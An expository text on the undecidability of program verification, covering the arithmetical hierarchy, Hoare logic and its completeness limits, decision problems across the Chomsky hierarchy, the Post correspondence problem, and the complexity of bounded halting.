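Rice's theorem implies that partial and total correctness are both undecidable for any specification that some programs meet and others don't, but total correctness is further from decidable. Logicians measure this distance by counting how often "there is" and "for every" alternate in the definition of a question. Stephen Kleene and Andrzej Mostowski independently devised the resulting ranking, the arithmetical hierarchy, in the 1940s.

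A program gives a wrong output if there is a permitted input x and a number of steps t such that the program halts on x within t steps with an unacceptable output. If the specification is checkable, meaning that a program can decide which inputs it permits and which outputs it accepts for them, we can test any pair (x, t). A search through all pairs then halts exactly when the program has a wrong output. Questions of the form "is there an n with a given decidable property?" make up the class Σ₁, and the pair (x, t) counts as one n because we can code two numbers as one. Σ₁ contains exactly the semi-decidable languages, which are the Type 0 languages, so the arithmetical hierarchy continues upward from the top of Chomsky's.

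A program is partially correct if, for every input x and number of steps t, its output is acceptable whenever it halts on x within t steps. Questions of this form make up the class Π₁. A search can refute partial correctness by finding a wrong output, but it can never confirm it, because there is always another pair (x, t) to try.

A program is totally correct if *for every* permitted input x *there is* a number of steps t within which the program halts with an acceptable output. Properties of this form make up the class Π₂. Search can fail to establish incorrectness as well as correctness, since a program may violate total correctness by running forever on some input, and no finite amount of running confirms that.

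| Question | Form | Class | Decidable with a halting oracle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the program halt on this input? | there is a step | Σ₁ | yes |
| Does some input give a wrong output? | there is an input and a step | Σ₁ | yes |
| Is the program partially correct? | for every input and step | Π₁ | yes |
| Does it halt on every input? | for every input there is a step | Π₂ | no |
| Is it totally correct? | for every input there is a step | Π₂ | no |
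| Do two programs compute the same function? | for every input and step there is a step | Π₂ | no |

These positions assume a checkable specification. Suppose instead that a program must determine whether a polynomial equation has an integer solution. We can confirm that a "no" is wrong by finding a solution, but no search confirms that a "yes" is wrong.

### Correctness with a halting oracle

The last column of the table refers to an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers every question of one kind. A halting oracle tells us whether a given ordinary program halts on a given input. With one, we could decide partial correctness by writing a program that searches for a wrong output and asking the oracle whether the search halts.

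Even with this oracle, we could not decide whether a program halts on every input. The proof uses oracle programs, which can consult the halting oracle while they run. The oracle answers questions only about ordinary programs. No oracle program can decide whether any given oracle program halts, because the proof of the halting theorem still works if `halts` and q are both oracle programs.

Now take any oracle program P and input x. We write an ordinary program T whose input is a string c. T treats c as a supposed record of a complete, halting run of P on x. The record must include the oracle's answers and, for every answer "halts", the number of steps after which the program in question halts. T works in two stages:

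1. It checks that each step in the record follows from P's instructions, that the run ends, and that every program recorded as halting does so after the stated number of steps. If any check fails, T halts.
2. Otherwise, it runs all the programs recorded as never halting, alternating between them. T halts if one of them does, and runs forever if none does.

T therefore runs forever on c exactly when c is a true record. If P halts on x, such a record exists, so T does not halt on every input. If P runs forever on x, no such record exists, so T halts on every input. An oracle program that decided whether ordinary programs halt on every input could then decide whether oracle programs halt, which no oracle program can do.

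Total correctness and equivalence, the other two Π₂ questions in the table, are at least as hard as deciding whether a program halts on every input. If a specification permits every input and accepts every output, total correctness means halting on every input. For equivalence, we can alter a program so that it outputs 0 whenever it halts. The original program halts on every input exactly when the altered one is equivalent to a program that outputs 0 on every input.

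With a halting oracle, we could still refute total correctness by search. We would go through the inputs, ask whether the program halts on each one, and check its output if it does. Kim (2024), in *Program Synthesis is Σ₃⁰-Complete*, places one level higher the question of whether some program in a given range meets a given specification. A yes answer means that *there is* a program such that *for every* input *there is* a step at which it halts with an acceptable output. An oracle for total correctness would make this question semi-decidable, because we could go through the programs and ask about each one. Kim also shows that the question drops to Σ₁ if the specification covers only a finite list of example inputs.

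### What testing can establish

A test runs a program on one input x for a limited number of steps t. Testing every pair (x, t) in turn eventually finds a wrong output if there is one, but we cannot compute in advance how much testing is enough. Suppose we could compute, from any program's text, a number *b* such that if the program ever gives a wrong output, it does so within *b* steps on at least one of the first *b* inputs. Running those tests would decide partial correctness, which is undecidable. So no computable rule, such as a million tests for every line of code, is adequate for all programs.

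*Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, an essay on verification, contains a ten-line program that takes an even number greater than 2 and looks for two primes that add up to it. If it finds none, it crashes. All its loops count down, so it always stops. The listing, which the essay warns may contain bugs, wrongly returns 3 for the input 4 because its check for primes accepts the remaining 1 as prime. With a correct check, the program crashes on some input if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and no number of successful tests can rule out a crash.

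Tests are even less informative about termination. If we run the division program with y = 0, we see only that it has not stopped yet. Waiting for a repeated configuration doesn't help, because q increases on every pass. But we can tell from the program's text that it will never stop, since subtracting 0 never changes r.

Tests can prove correctness when we also know something about the program's text. Suppose a program should return the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, and its text is a single polynomial in *n* with no power higher than *n*². If it gives the right answers for *n* = 1, 2 and 3, it is right for every *n*, because the correct answer, *n*(*n* + 1)/2, is also such a polynomial, and two such polynomials that agree at three points are identical. If a specification permits only finitely many inputs, testing them all also proves total correctness, provided every run finishes.

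### Proving a program correct

In a 1949 talk, Turing proposed that programmers attach assertions to a program so that someone else could check them one at a time. He demonstrated the idea on a factorial program. Robert Floyd turned it into a formal method for flowcharts in 1967, and two years later Hoare gave rules for programs written as text. Apt and Olderog describe Hoare's logic as the most influential method of verifying programs.

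Hoare's logic proves statements of the form {P} S {Q}, now called Hoare triples. Such a triple means that if P is true when the program S starts, and S halts, then Q is true at the end. It therefore expresses partial correctness. Hoare's original system has four main rules:

- **Assignment.** To establish P after x := t, it is enough to establish beforehand the statement that results from replacing x with t in P. For example, {r − y ≥ 0} r := r − y {r ≥ 0}.
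- **Composition.** From {P} S₁ {R} and {R} S₂ {Q}, we can conclude {P} S₁; S₂ {Q}.
- **Loops.** If {P and B} S {P}, then {P} while B do S {P and not B}. The statement P is a loop invariant, which each pass through the loop preserves.
- **Consequence.** From {P₁} S {Q₁}, we can conclude {P} S {Q} if P implies P₁ and Q₁ implies Q.

For the division program, a suitable invariant is x = r + y·q. It holds after lines 1 and 2, because x = x + y·0. If it holds before a pass through the loop, it holds afterward, because r + y·q = (r − y) + y·(q + 1). When the loop ends, y ≤ r is false, so r < y. Together, the invariant and this inequality are the specification. Hoare's full proof takes twelve lines.

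To prove total correctness, we also need a quantity that decreases on every pass but never becomes negative. If y is positive, r is such a quantity. The invariant must also state that r ≥ 0 and y > 0. In his 1949 talk, Turing had already suggested using a decreasing quantity.

An algorithm can decide whether a given text is a valid proof that a given program meets its specification. It checks each line against the rules and the earlier lines, and it always finishes because a proof has finitely many lines. Implications used in the consequence rule need their own proofs from fixed axioms, which the algorithm can check in the same way. If no proof is supplied, correctness is undecidable. In the proof for the division program, finding the invariant is the only step that isn't routine.

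### True statements without proofs

A sound system with checkable proofs cannot prove every true triple. Since no final state satisfies "false", the triple {true} S {false} is true exactly when S never halts, whatever its starting values. As we saw with set theory, no such system can prove this triple for every S that never halts. Cook (1978), in *Soundness and Completeness of an Axiom System for Program Verification*, and Winskel, in *Completeness of the Hoare rules*, use triples of this form to show that proof systems for programs are incomplete.

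Winskel uses a similar argument to derive Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which says that no sound, checkable system proves every true statement of arithmetic. The proof translates "this program never halts" into a statement about whole numbers. The main obstacle is that a run is a sequence of states of no fixed length, while arithmetic refers only to single numbers. Gödel found a way to code any finite sequence of numbers as just two numbers, *a* and *b*. The first number in the sequence is the remainder when we divide *a* by 1 + *b*, the second is the remainder when we divide *a* by 1 + 2*b*, and so on. For example, *a* = 56 and *b* = 2 code a variable that counts down from 2 to 0, because dividing 56 by 3, 5 and 7 leaves remainders 2, 1 and 0.

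Runs of a program can be coded as numbers, so "the program never halts" becomes a statement of arithmetic: "no numbers *a*, *b* and *k* code a halting run of length *k*". A sound, checkable system that proved every true statement of arithmetic would let us semi-decide non-halting. Non-halting is not semi-decidable, so no such system exists. This is a form of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which he proved in 1931 without a general definition of computation, by constructing a statement that is true exactly when the system cannot prove it.

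Proofs of termination have a similar gap. Given a sound system, a program can list all the deciders that the system proves to halt on every input. By the earlier diagonal argument, no computable list of deciders covers every decidable language. So some decidable language has no decider that the system can prove halts on every input.

Despite these results, any program that never halts can be proved not to halt in some sound proof system. We can add the fact that it never halts as an axiom to a sound system, and the new system is still sound and proves the fact in one line. But it is difficult to know that the new axiom is true.

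### Cook's relative completeness theorem

Hoare's rules rely on a separate source of truths about numbers, because the consequence rule uses implications such as "if x = r + y·q, then x = (r − y) + y·(q + 1)". Cook asked whether the rules would be complete if an oracle supplied every true implication, a property logicians call *relative completeness*. He proved that the rules have this property for a small language with loops and non-recursive procedures, provided that the assertion language is expressive. This means that for every program and every precondition, the assertion language can define the set of possible final states.

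Expressiveness ensures that every loop has a suitable invariant. Cook's invariant describes exactly the states that the loop can reach after any number of passes, starting from a state that satisfies the precondition. Each pass preserves it, and when the loop ends, the state must satisfy the postcondition, because the triple we are proving is true.

Arithmetic with addition and multiplication can describe whole program runs through Gödel's coding, but no program can list all its truths, so some true implications are unprovable. Arithmetic with addition alone is decidable, but it cannot express all the invariants. If it could define the possible final states of every program, every semi-decidable set would be decidable. If any choice of assertions about whole numbers avoided both problems, we could list every program that never halts, which is impossible.

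*Recursive assertions are not enough* shows that we also can't rely only on assertions that a program can evaluate. We can see why from a program with two halves. The first half can output any program that answers "yes" when given its own text, and no other program. The second half takes a program p, runs p on p's own text, and reports an error if p answers "no". The combined program never reports an error. To prove this with the composition rule, we need an intermediate assertion that is true of every program that answers "yes" on its own text and false of every program that answers "no".

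Suppose a program d always halts and decides such an assertion. Let e be the program that gives the opposite answer to d. As in the proof of the halting theorem, either answer d gives about e is wrong. The intermediate assertion is therefore undecidable, even though the precondition and postcondition are trivial to check. We can still check a proof that uses the assertion, because the checker only has to verify the proof's steps, not evaluate the assertion.

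### Clarke's limits

Some programming languages have no relatively complete system of Hoare rules. *Programming language constructs for which it is impossible to obtain good Hoare axiom systems* (Clarke, 1979) identifies a combination of features that makes such a system impossible. The proof is in the 1977 conference version.

Clarke considered programs whose variables can take only finitely many values, such as 0 and 1. A procedure can then decide every assertion by trying all the values, and an assertion can define any set of states by listing them. This meets both of Cook's requirements, so a sound and relatively complete system would let us list all programs that never halt for any starting values. We can also list the programs that halt for some starting values by running them. Every program would be in exactly one of these lists, so by Post's theorem about complements we could decide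 which programs never halt.

Halting is decidable for programs with only loops. They have finitely many states, like finite automata, so they either halt or repeat a state. Ordinary recursive procedures add a stack of unfinished calls, which makes the program resemble a pushdown automaton, but halting remains decidable.

The contradiction appears when a language combines five features:

- procedures can take other procedures as arguments;
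- procedures can call themselves;
- names inside a procedure refer to the variables in force where the programmer defined it (static scope);
- procedures can use variables defined outside them;
- procedures can contain other procedures.

ALGOL 60 and Pascal have all five features, which together let a program read values deep in the stack without removing the ones above. Such a program can use its stack as a queue, adding values at one end and taking them from the other, and a machine with a queue can do whatever a Turing machine can. Halting is therefore undecidable even if every variable has only two possible values, so no relatively complete proof system exists.

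Clarke claimed that removing any one of the five features makes such a system possible, as long as no procedure can receive itself as an argument. He proved this for static scope. According to Apt and Olderog, his argument about outside variables had an error that Hans Langmaack and Olderog found in 1980. In 1989 Steven German, Clarke and Joseph Halpern supplied the missing system in a paper of more than 90 pages.

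Coroutines, routines that pass control back and forth and resume where they left off, are a second example. If both routines can use recursion, each has its own stack. Two stacks can store the parts of a Turing machine's tape to the left and right of its head, so halting is again undecidable and no relatively complete system exists. For coroutines without recursion, Clarke reports a sound and relatively complete system.

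## At which level of the hierarchy does each question become undecidable?

Clarke's results on halting show that whether a question about programs is decidable can depend on the kind of memory the programs have. The Chomsky hierarchy lets us make the same comparison for other questions. In the table, D means that one procedure answers the question for every grammar or automaton of the given kind, and U means that no procedure does.

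| Question | Type 3 | Deterministic context-free | Type 2 | Type 1 | Type 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership: does it generate a given string? | D | D | D | D | U |
| Emptiness: does it generate no strings? | D | D | D | U | U |
| Finiteness: does it generate finitely many strings? | D | D | D | U | U |
| Universality: does it generate every string? | D | D | U | U | U |
| Equivalence: do two of them generate the same language? | D | D | U | U | U |
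| Empty intersection: do two of them have no string in common? | D | U | U | U | U |
| Ambiguity: does some string have two derivation trees? | D | never | U | U | U |

The deterministic context-free languages, which are those that deterministic pushdown automata accept, lie between Types 3 and 2. We can convert a description of any kind in the table into a description of any kind to its right, so a question that is undecidable in one column is also undecidable in every column further right.

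Bar-Hillel, Perles and Shamir proved most of the results for Type 2 in *On formal properties of simple phrase structure grammars* (1961). Landweber's *Decision Problems of Phrase-Structure Grammars* (1964) included a table for Chomsky's four types and showed that emptiness and finiteness are undecidable at Type 1.

Published tables do not all agree. The University of Iowa's *Summary of Language Decision Problems* (2001) lists equivalence of deterministic context-free languages as undecidable, although Géraud Sénizergues had proved it decidable in 1997. It also marks ambiguity "not applicable" for Types 1 and 0, whose derivations do not generally form trees. Eickel and Loeckx's *The Relation Between Derivations and Syntactical Structures in Phrase-Structure Grammars* gives conditions under which a Type 0 derivation still determines a sentence's structure. Our table marks ambiguity U for both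 types because any definition that agrees with the usual one on Type 2 grammars makes the question undecidable for Types 1 and 0 too.

### Finite automata

A finite automaton accepts at least one string exactly when an accepting state can be reached from its start state. Queen's University's *Decidability and undecidability* (2018) therefore treats emptiness as a graph search. To test whether a deterministic automaton accepts every string, we swap its accepting and non-accepting states and check whether the new automaton accepts nothing.

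To compare two deterministic automata, we build a third that runs both at once and has one state for each pair of their states. If the third automaton accepts a string when both of the originals do, it accepts nothing exactly when the originals have no string in common. If it instead accepts a string when only one of them does, it accepts nothing exactly when the originals are equivalent.

Two automata with *m* and *n* states are equivalent if they agree on all strings shorter than *mn* symbols. *Automata, languages, and grammars* (Moore, 2019) sets this bound as an exercise. For automata with two and three states over the alphabet {0, 1}, we need to test only the 63 strings of up to five symbols. No procedure can compute such a bound for programs in general.

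### Emptiness for context-free grammars

To find out whether a Type 2 grammar generates any string, we mark every variable that can produce a string of terminals. Consider this grammar:

1. S → AB
2. A → *a*
3. B → C*b*
4. C → *c*B

Rule 2 lets us mark A. We can mark another variable only if it has a rule whose right side contains no unmarked variables. Rules 1 and 4 have B on the right side, and rule 3 has C, so we can't mark anything else. S remains unmarked, so the language is empty. Any derivation from S goes on forever, because B and C keep producing each other.

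Suppose we add rule 5, C → AA. We can now mark C, then B because of rule 3, and finally S because of rule 1. The grammar generates *aaab*:

S ⇒ AB ⇒ *a*B ⇒ *a*C*b* ⇒ *a*AA*b* ⇒ *aa*A*b* ⇒ *aaab*.

The procedure always ends, because each pass through the rules either marks a new variable or is the last.

A Type 2 grammar generates infinitely many strings exactly when the derivation of some string can include a loop in which a variable produces itself and at least one terminal. In the extended grammar, B ⇒ C*b* ⇒ *c*B*b* is such a loop, and repeating it gives *aaab*, *acaabb*, *accaabbb* and so on. A procedure can check for such loops because a grammar has finitely many variables.

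The marking procedure works because a Type 2 rule applies to a variable regardless of its neighbors. With Type 1 rules, B might produce terminals next to an *a* but not next to a *c*, so we could not mark it without knowing where it occurs.

### Computation histories

Pushdown automata are much weaker than Turing machines, but they can check a Turing machine's work. An accepting history of a machine M on an input *w* is a string that lists the configurations of a run that starts on *w* and ends with the answer yes. We put # between configurations and write every second one backward. The run of the even-length machine on 11 was E11□ ⇒ □O1□ ⇒ □□E□ ⇒ □□□Y, so its history is

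E11□#□1O□#□□E□#Y□□□.

All the configurations in a history must show the same number of squares, but they may include more blanks than the run needs.

A pushdown automaton can check one step of the run. It puts E11□ on its stack and then removes one symbol at a time while reading the next configuration. The next configuration has to be written backward because a stack returns the last symbol first. The two configurations must match except near the state symbol, where the automaton checks that the change follows M's rules. This check empties the stack, so the automaton has no record of the second configuration to compare with the third.

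We therefore use two automata, P and Q. P compares the first configuration with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. Q compares the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, and also checks that the history starts with M on *w* and ends with the answer yes. A string is an accepting history exactly when both automata accept it. So P and Q accept a common string exactly when M answers yes on *w*, and whether M does so is undecidable by the halting theorem. Both automata are deterministic, so empty intersection is already undecidable for deterministic context-free languages.

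One nondeterministic pushdown automaton can recognize all the strings that are *not* accepting histories, because it needs to find only one mistake. For example, a string that begins E11□#□1E□ has an E where there should be an O. The automaton guesses which configuration is wrong, compares it with the one before, and accepts if the second doesn't follow from the first. It can find other mistakes, such as a wrong starting configuration, without using its stack.

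We can convert this automaton into a Type 2 grammar. If M accepts *w*, the grammar misses the accepting histories. Otherwise, it generates every string over its alphabet. *Therefore, no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary Type 2 grammar generates every string.* Equivalence of two Type 2 grammars is also undecidable, since we could otherwise test whether a grammar generates every string by comparing it with one that does.

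As with partial correctness, a search can refute universality but not confirm it. We can still prove that particular grammars generate every string. For example, the rules S → 0S, S → 1S and S → ε generate every string of 0s and 1s.

According to Hoogeboom's *Undecidable Problems for Context-free Grammars*, the main results relating context-free grammars to Turing machine runs come from a 1967 paper by Juris Hartmanis. Bar-Hillel and colleagues had proved the same questions undecidable in 1961 by another method, which we describe below.

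Some of these questions become much harder when the automata read infinite strings, as they do when modeling a system that never shuts down. Finkel (2009) proved in *Highly Undecidable Problems for Infinite Computations* that universality and equivalence for pushdown automata on infinite strings lie above every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. Emptiness remains decidable for these automata.

### Emptiness at Type 1

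A linear bounded automaton can check a whole history by itself. It moves back and forth between neighboring configurations, crossing off symbols as it compares them, and it needs no more tape than the history occupies. The accepting histories of M on *w* therefore form a Type 1 language, which is empty exactly when M does not answer yes on *w*. So *no procedure can decide, for every Type 1 grammar, whether it generates any string at all.*

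We can reach the same conclusion from the automata P and Q. Landweber (1963) proved in *Three theorems on phrase structure grammars of type 1* that the intersection of two Type 1 languages is also Type 1. The languages of P and Q are Type 2, and therefore also Type 1.

Finiteness is undecidable for the same reason. If M has one accepting history on *w*, it has infinitely many, because we can add blanks to every configuration.

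The automaton's input is the history, not *w*. The history is at least as long as the stretch of tape that M used, so the automaton has enough tape to check it even when M uses far more tape than *w* occupies. Checking a given history is easy, but to establish that the language is empty, we would have to rule out every possible history, and there is no limit on how long a history can be.

### The Post correspondence problem

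The other standard way to prove such results is through a puzzle that Post published in 1946. We have a finite set of tiles, each with one string on the top and another on the bottom, and can use each tile as often as we like. The question is whether we can place tiles in a row so that the top and the bottom spell the same string. Hopcroft and Ullman give this example, with letters added here to name the tiles:

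| Tile | *p* | *q* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 10111 | 10 |
| Bottom | 111 | 10 | 0 |

The row *qppr* is a solution, because both top and bottom spell 101111110.

A search through all rows of tiles finds a solution if one exists, but even small puzzles can have long solutions. One puzzle in lecture slides from Texas A&M University has four tiles, 001/0, 01/011, 01/101 and 10/001, but its shortest solution uses 66 tiles.

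Some puzzles obviously have no solution. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Post correspondence problem* uses the tiles *aab*/*aa* and *a*/*baa*. A solution would have to start with *aab*/*aa*, because the strings on the other tile begin with different letters. The next two tiles would both have to be *a*/*baa*, which gives *aabaa* on the top and *aabaabaa* on the bottom. The next letter on the top must be *b*, but neither tile has a top that begins with *b*.

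Other puzzles never reach a dead end. With Hopcroft and Ullman's tiles 10/101, 011/11 and 101/011, we have to start with 10/101 and then use 101/011 forever, and the bottom stays one symbol ahead. We can see from the pattern that the top and bottom will never match, but a program that only tried longer and longer rows would never stop.

Post proved that no procedure solves every such puzzle. We can prove this by turning a machine's run into a puzzle. For the even-length machine on 11, the first tile is #/#E11□#. Other tiles copy a symbol, such as 1/1, or carry out a rule of the machine, such as E1/□O. The top has to catch up with the bottom, so we must choose tiles that spell out the first configuration on the top. These tiles add the next configuration to the bottom:

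```
top:     #      E1 1 □ #
bottom:  #E11□# □O 1 □ #
```

The bottom therefore stays one configuration ahead as long as the machine runs. If the machine accepts, the accepting state Y appears, and tiles such as □Y/Y let the top catch up by removing one square at a time. The last tile is Y##/#. A solution exists exactly when the machine accepts. Hopcroft and Ullman also show how to add markers to the tiles so that any solution must begin with the intended first tile.

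Post's proof translated a type of rewriting system into tiles, and *Another proof of undecidability for the correspondence decision problem* (2014) gives a simpler proof that starts from the same type of system. *Verification of PCP-Related Computational Reductions in Coq* (2017) describes a computer-checked chain of reductions from the halting problem to string rewriting, then to Post's puzzle, and then to the problem of deciding whether two context-free grammars have no string in common.

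The last step in that chain is short. For our example with tiles *p*, *q* and *r*, we write one grammar for the tops and one for the bottoms:

- A → 1A*p*, A → 10111A*q*, A → 10A*r*, A → 1*p*, A → 10111*q*, A → 10*r*
- B → 111B*p*, B → 10B*q*, B → 0B*r*, B → 111*p*, B → 10*q*, B → 0*r*

Each grammar generates the string that a row of tiles spells, followed by the tiles' names in reverse order. The solution *qppr* corresponds to the string 101111110*rppq*, which both grammars generate. The grammars share a string exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

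These grammars also show that ambiguity is undecidable. Adding the rules S → A and S → B combines them into one grammar, which is ambiguous exactly when they share a string. A shared string has two derivation trees, one through A and one through B. No other string has two, because the tile names determine the rest of the derivation. Hopcroft and Ullman credit this result to David Cantor, Robert Floyd, and Chomsky with Marcel-Paul Schützenberger, who proved it independently in 1962 and 1963.

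Ambiguity is a practical problem in programming languages because two compilers might interpret the same text differently. Language designers can avoid it by using grammars written for deterministic pushdown automata. These grammars are never ambiguous because the automaton has only one possible run on each text.

### Equivalence of deterministic pushdown automata

Seymour Ginsburg and Sheila Greibach asked in 1966 whether a procedure can decide if two deterministic pushdown automata accept the same language. Hopcroft and Ullman still listed the question as open in 1969.

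There was reason to expect equivalence of deterministic pushdown automata to be undecidable. Any such automaton Q can be modified to accept exactly the strings it originally rejected. Another automaton P has no string in common with Q exactly when the modified Q accepts every string that P accepts. An algorithm for inclusion would therefore decide whether two automata have a string in common, which is undecidable, so inclusion is undecidable too. Two languages are equal exactly when each includes the other, so equivalence seems to combine two undecidable questions.

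Sénizergues (1997) proved in *The equivalence problem for deterministic pushdown automata is decidable* that an algorithm can determine whether two such automata accept the same language. The algorithm alternates between two procedures, as in Post's theorem about complements. One tests strings in order, looking for a string that only one of the automata accepts. The other looks for a proof that the automata are equivalent, in a formal system that has such a proof for every equivalent pair. The difficult part was finding this formal system and showing that it is complete. The full version, published in 2001, is 166 pages long, and Sénizergues received the Gödel Prize for it in 2002 (ACM SIGACT, *2002 Gödel Prize*, 2002).

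A proof of this kind gives no limit on how long the search will take. According to IRIF, a computer science institute in Paris, Colin Stirling found an algorithm in 2002 with a computable bound. The bound is a tower of exponents whose height grows with the size of the automata. *Equivalence of pushdown automata via first-order grammars* (2018) calls the true difficulty "far from clear", since nobody has ruled out a polynomial-time algorithm. *Simple grammar bisimilarity, with an application to session type equivalence* (2024) still lists the tower as the upper bound. *LALBLC*, by Henry and Sénizergues, describes a program that tests whether two automata are equivalent.

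### Greibach's theorem

Rice's theorem makes every non-trivial property of Type 0 languages undecidable. It cannot hold for Type 2 languages, because emptiness is non-trivial but decidable for them. In 1968 Greibach found a weaker version that does hold. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Post Correspondence Problem* calls it "a sort of version of Rice's theorem" for families of languages.

For a language L and a letter *a*, let L/*a* be the language we get by taking the strings in L that end in *a* and removing that *a*. For context-free languages, Greibach's theorem states that a property is undecidable if it meets three conditions:

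- every regular language has it;
- some context-free language lacks it;
- whenever L has it, so does L/*a* for every letter *a*.

The proof is a reduction from universality. Let L₀ be a context-free language that lacks the property. Given a context-free grammar for a language L, we construct a grammar for the language L₁ of all strings of the form *u*#*v* in which *u* is in L₀ or *v* is in L.

If L contains every string, then L₁ contains *u*#*v* for all *u* and *v*. This is a regular language, so L₁ has the property. If L lacks some string *v*, then L₁ contains *u*#*v* exactly when *u* is in L₀. Removing the letters of #*v* one at a time therefore turns L₁ into L₀. If L₁ had the property, L₀ would have it too, but L₀ does not. So L₁ has the property exactly when L contains every string, which is undecidable.

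It follows that no procedure can decide whether a given Type 2 grammar generates a regular language, or whether its language has an unambiguous grammar. The theorem does not apply to emptiness or finiteness, because some regular languages are neither empty nor finite.

Hoogeboom shows that no algorithm can find an equivalent finite automaton for every Type 2 grammar whose language is regular. From any machine M, Hoogeboom constructs a grammar that generates either every string or every string except one, depending on whether M accepts the empty input. A finite automaton can recognize the language in either case, but no algorithm can always determine which automaton is correct.

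By contrast, it is decidable whether a deterministic pushdown automaton recognizes a regular language. The proof of Greibach's theorem does not apply to these automata because universality is decidable for them.

### Do Type 0 grammars make verification undecidable?

Verification usually concerns a program's behavior on all inputs, and questions about all inputs become undecidable well before Type 0. Programs with unlimited memory are as powerful as Type 0 grammars, and for them we cannot always determine even what the program does on one given input.

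Suppose that a program's memory is proportional to the length of its input. On any one input, it has finitely many configurations, so we can run it until it either stops or repeats one. Now take any machine M and input *w*, and consider this program:

```
1  check(s):
2      if s is an accepting history of M on w:
3          crash
4      else:
5          return "ok"
```

The program can carry out line 2 with memory proportional to the length of s, as a linear bounded automaton does. It halts on every input, so we can always find out whether a particular input makes it crash. But some input makes it crash if and only if M answers yes on *w*, so no procedure can decide, for every program of this kind, whether some input makes it crash.

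Verification also remains undecidable for programs that are guaranteed to halt. The University of Iowa's summary lists membership as decidable for Turing machines that halt on every input, but emptiness, finiteness, universality, equivalence and empty intersection as undecidable.

Limiting memory makes total correctness less undecidable. For programs with unlimited memory, it belongs to Π₂. If memory is proportional to the input's length and the specification is checkable, we can decide whether the program handles any given input correctly. Checking inputs one by one will then find a violation if one exists, so total correctness drops to Π₁, the same class as partial correctness.

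For a pushdown automaton, we can decide whether any input leads to an error state, because this is an emptiness question. Whether a more detailed specification is decidable depends on what it requires. For example, we can decide whether a Type 2 grammar generates only strings of even length by combining a pushdown automaton for the grammar with a finite automaton that accepts odd-length strings, then checking whether they accept any string in common. But no procedure can decide whether a Type 2 grammar generates every string of even length.

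## Does the limit apply to real computers, whose memory is finite?

The halting theorem and Rice's theorem concern programs with unlimited memory, which no physical computer has, so one might object that they don't apply to real software. An article in IEEE Spectrum (1996) noted that finite-state models cover every software system that runs on a digital computer.

To make the objection precise, take a closed deterministic machine with *n* bits of memory. "Closed" means that nothing reaches the machine from outside while it runs, and "deterministic" means that its current state fixes the next one. A state here is the complete contents of the memory, including the record of which instruction comes next, so there are at most 2ⁿ states. If the machine has not halted after 2ⁿ steps, it has passed through 2ⁿ + 1 states, counting the one it started in, so some state has occurred twice. The machine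 then does exactly what it did the first time, and goes around the same loop forever. *Running the machine for 2ⁿ steps therefore decides whether it halts.*

For example, suppose a machine's three bits hold a number from 0 to 7. At each step, the machine halts if the number is 0. Otherwise it adds 2 and drops any carry past the third bit, so 6 becomes 0 and 7 becomes 1.

| Start | Run | Answer |
|---|---|---|
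| 010 | 010 → 100 → 110 → 000 | halts |
| 001 | 001 → 011 → 101 → 111 → 001 | runs forever |

With three bits, eight steps are always enough to tell whether the machine halts. If we try all eight starting values, we find that it halts on exactly the even ones. We can decide correctness in the same way if the specification is checkable, by running the program from every permitted starting state and checking each result.

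This argument is valid, so the halting theorem does not apply to a closed machine with a fixed amount of memory. The replies are about how long the procedure takes and whether programmers' questions are about such a machine.

### The number of states

A kilobyte of memory has 8,192 bits, so it can be in 2⁸¹⁹² states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. Even 15 bytes have too many states to run through. A program that counts through every value of a 15-byte variable before stopping takes at least 2¹²⁰ steps, which at 10¹⁸ steps per second would take about 42 billion years, three times the age of the universe. Marvin Minsky warned in 1967 that arguments based mainly on a machine's finiteness may not mean much. He gave the example of a computer with a million two-state parts. The number of possible states for such a machine has about 300,000 digits.

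The counting program's text makes it obvious that the program stops, so nobody has to run it to find out. A program can therefore have many states and still be easy to analyze. Perhaps some clever procedure could avoid a long run for every program.

*Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* adds a step limit to the proof of the halting theorem to show that no checker that works for every program can be much faster than running the program. Suppose a checker determines whether any program halts on any input within *t* steps, and always answers in slightly fewer than *t* steps. We can then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program keeps going for another *t* steps if the answer is yes and stops at once, within the limit, if the answer is no, so the checker is wrong either way. The exact bound depends on how efficiently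 one machine can simulate another.

The same argument works for memory. A checker that handles every program using up to *m* bits of memory needs almost *m* bits itself. Otherwise, a program with *m* bits could run the checker on its own text and do the opposite of the checker's answer.

### How hard is bounded halting?

Complexity theory classifies decidable problems by how much time or memory they require as the input gets longer. Three classes matter here:

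- **P** contains the problems that a machine can decide in polynomial time.
- **PSPACE** contains the problems that a machine can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- **EXPTIME** contains the problems that a machine can decide in at most 2^*p*(*n*) steps on inputs of length *n*, for some polynomial *p*.

P lies within PSPACE because a machine reaches at most one new square per step. Minea (2019) notes in *PSPACE-Completeness. Games* that PSPACE lies within EXPTIME because a machine with polynomial memory has at most exponentially many configurations. A problem is complete for PSPACE or EXPTIME if it belongs to the class and every problem in the class has a polynomial-time reduction to it. A polynomial-time procedure for one complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in the class.

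The table shows what happens to the halting problem for a machine M and input *w* when we add a limit.

| Question | How we write the limit | Difficulty | Is a polynomial-time procedure possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does M halt on *w* within *t* steps? | *t* marks | in P | yes |
| Does M halt on *w* using at most *m* squares? | *m* marks | PSPACE-complete | only if P = PSPACE |
| Does M halt on *w* within *t* steps? | *t* in binary | EXPTIME-complete | no |
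| Does M halt on *w*? | no limit | undecidable | no |

How we write the limit matters because the classes measure time and memory against the length of the question. A limit of a million steps takes a million marks to write in tally marks but only 20 digits in binary. Simulating a million steps is not much more work than reading a million marks, but it is far more work than reading 20 digits.

For the memory limit, we can simulate M while counting its steps, and answer no if M exceeds the limit or the count exceeds the number of possible configurations. That number is exponential in *m*, but writing it down takes only polynomial memory, so the problem is in PSPACE. To show that it is PSPACE-complete, take any problem in PSPACE and a machine D that decides it using at most *p*(*n*) squares. We alter D so that it loops forever instead of answering no. Then D halts on *w* within *p*(*n*) squares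 exactly when the answer for *w* is yes. Writing out D, *w* and *p*(*n*) marks takes polynomial time, so this reduction shows that the problem is PSPACE-complete.

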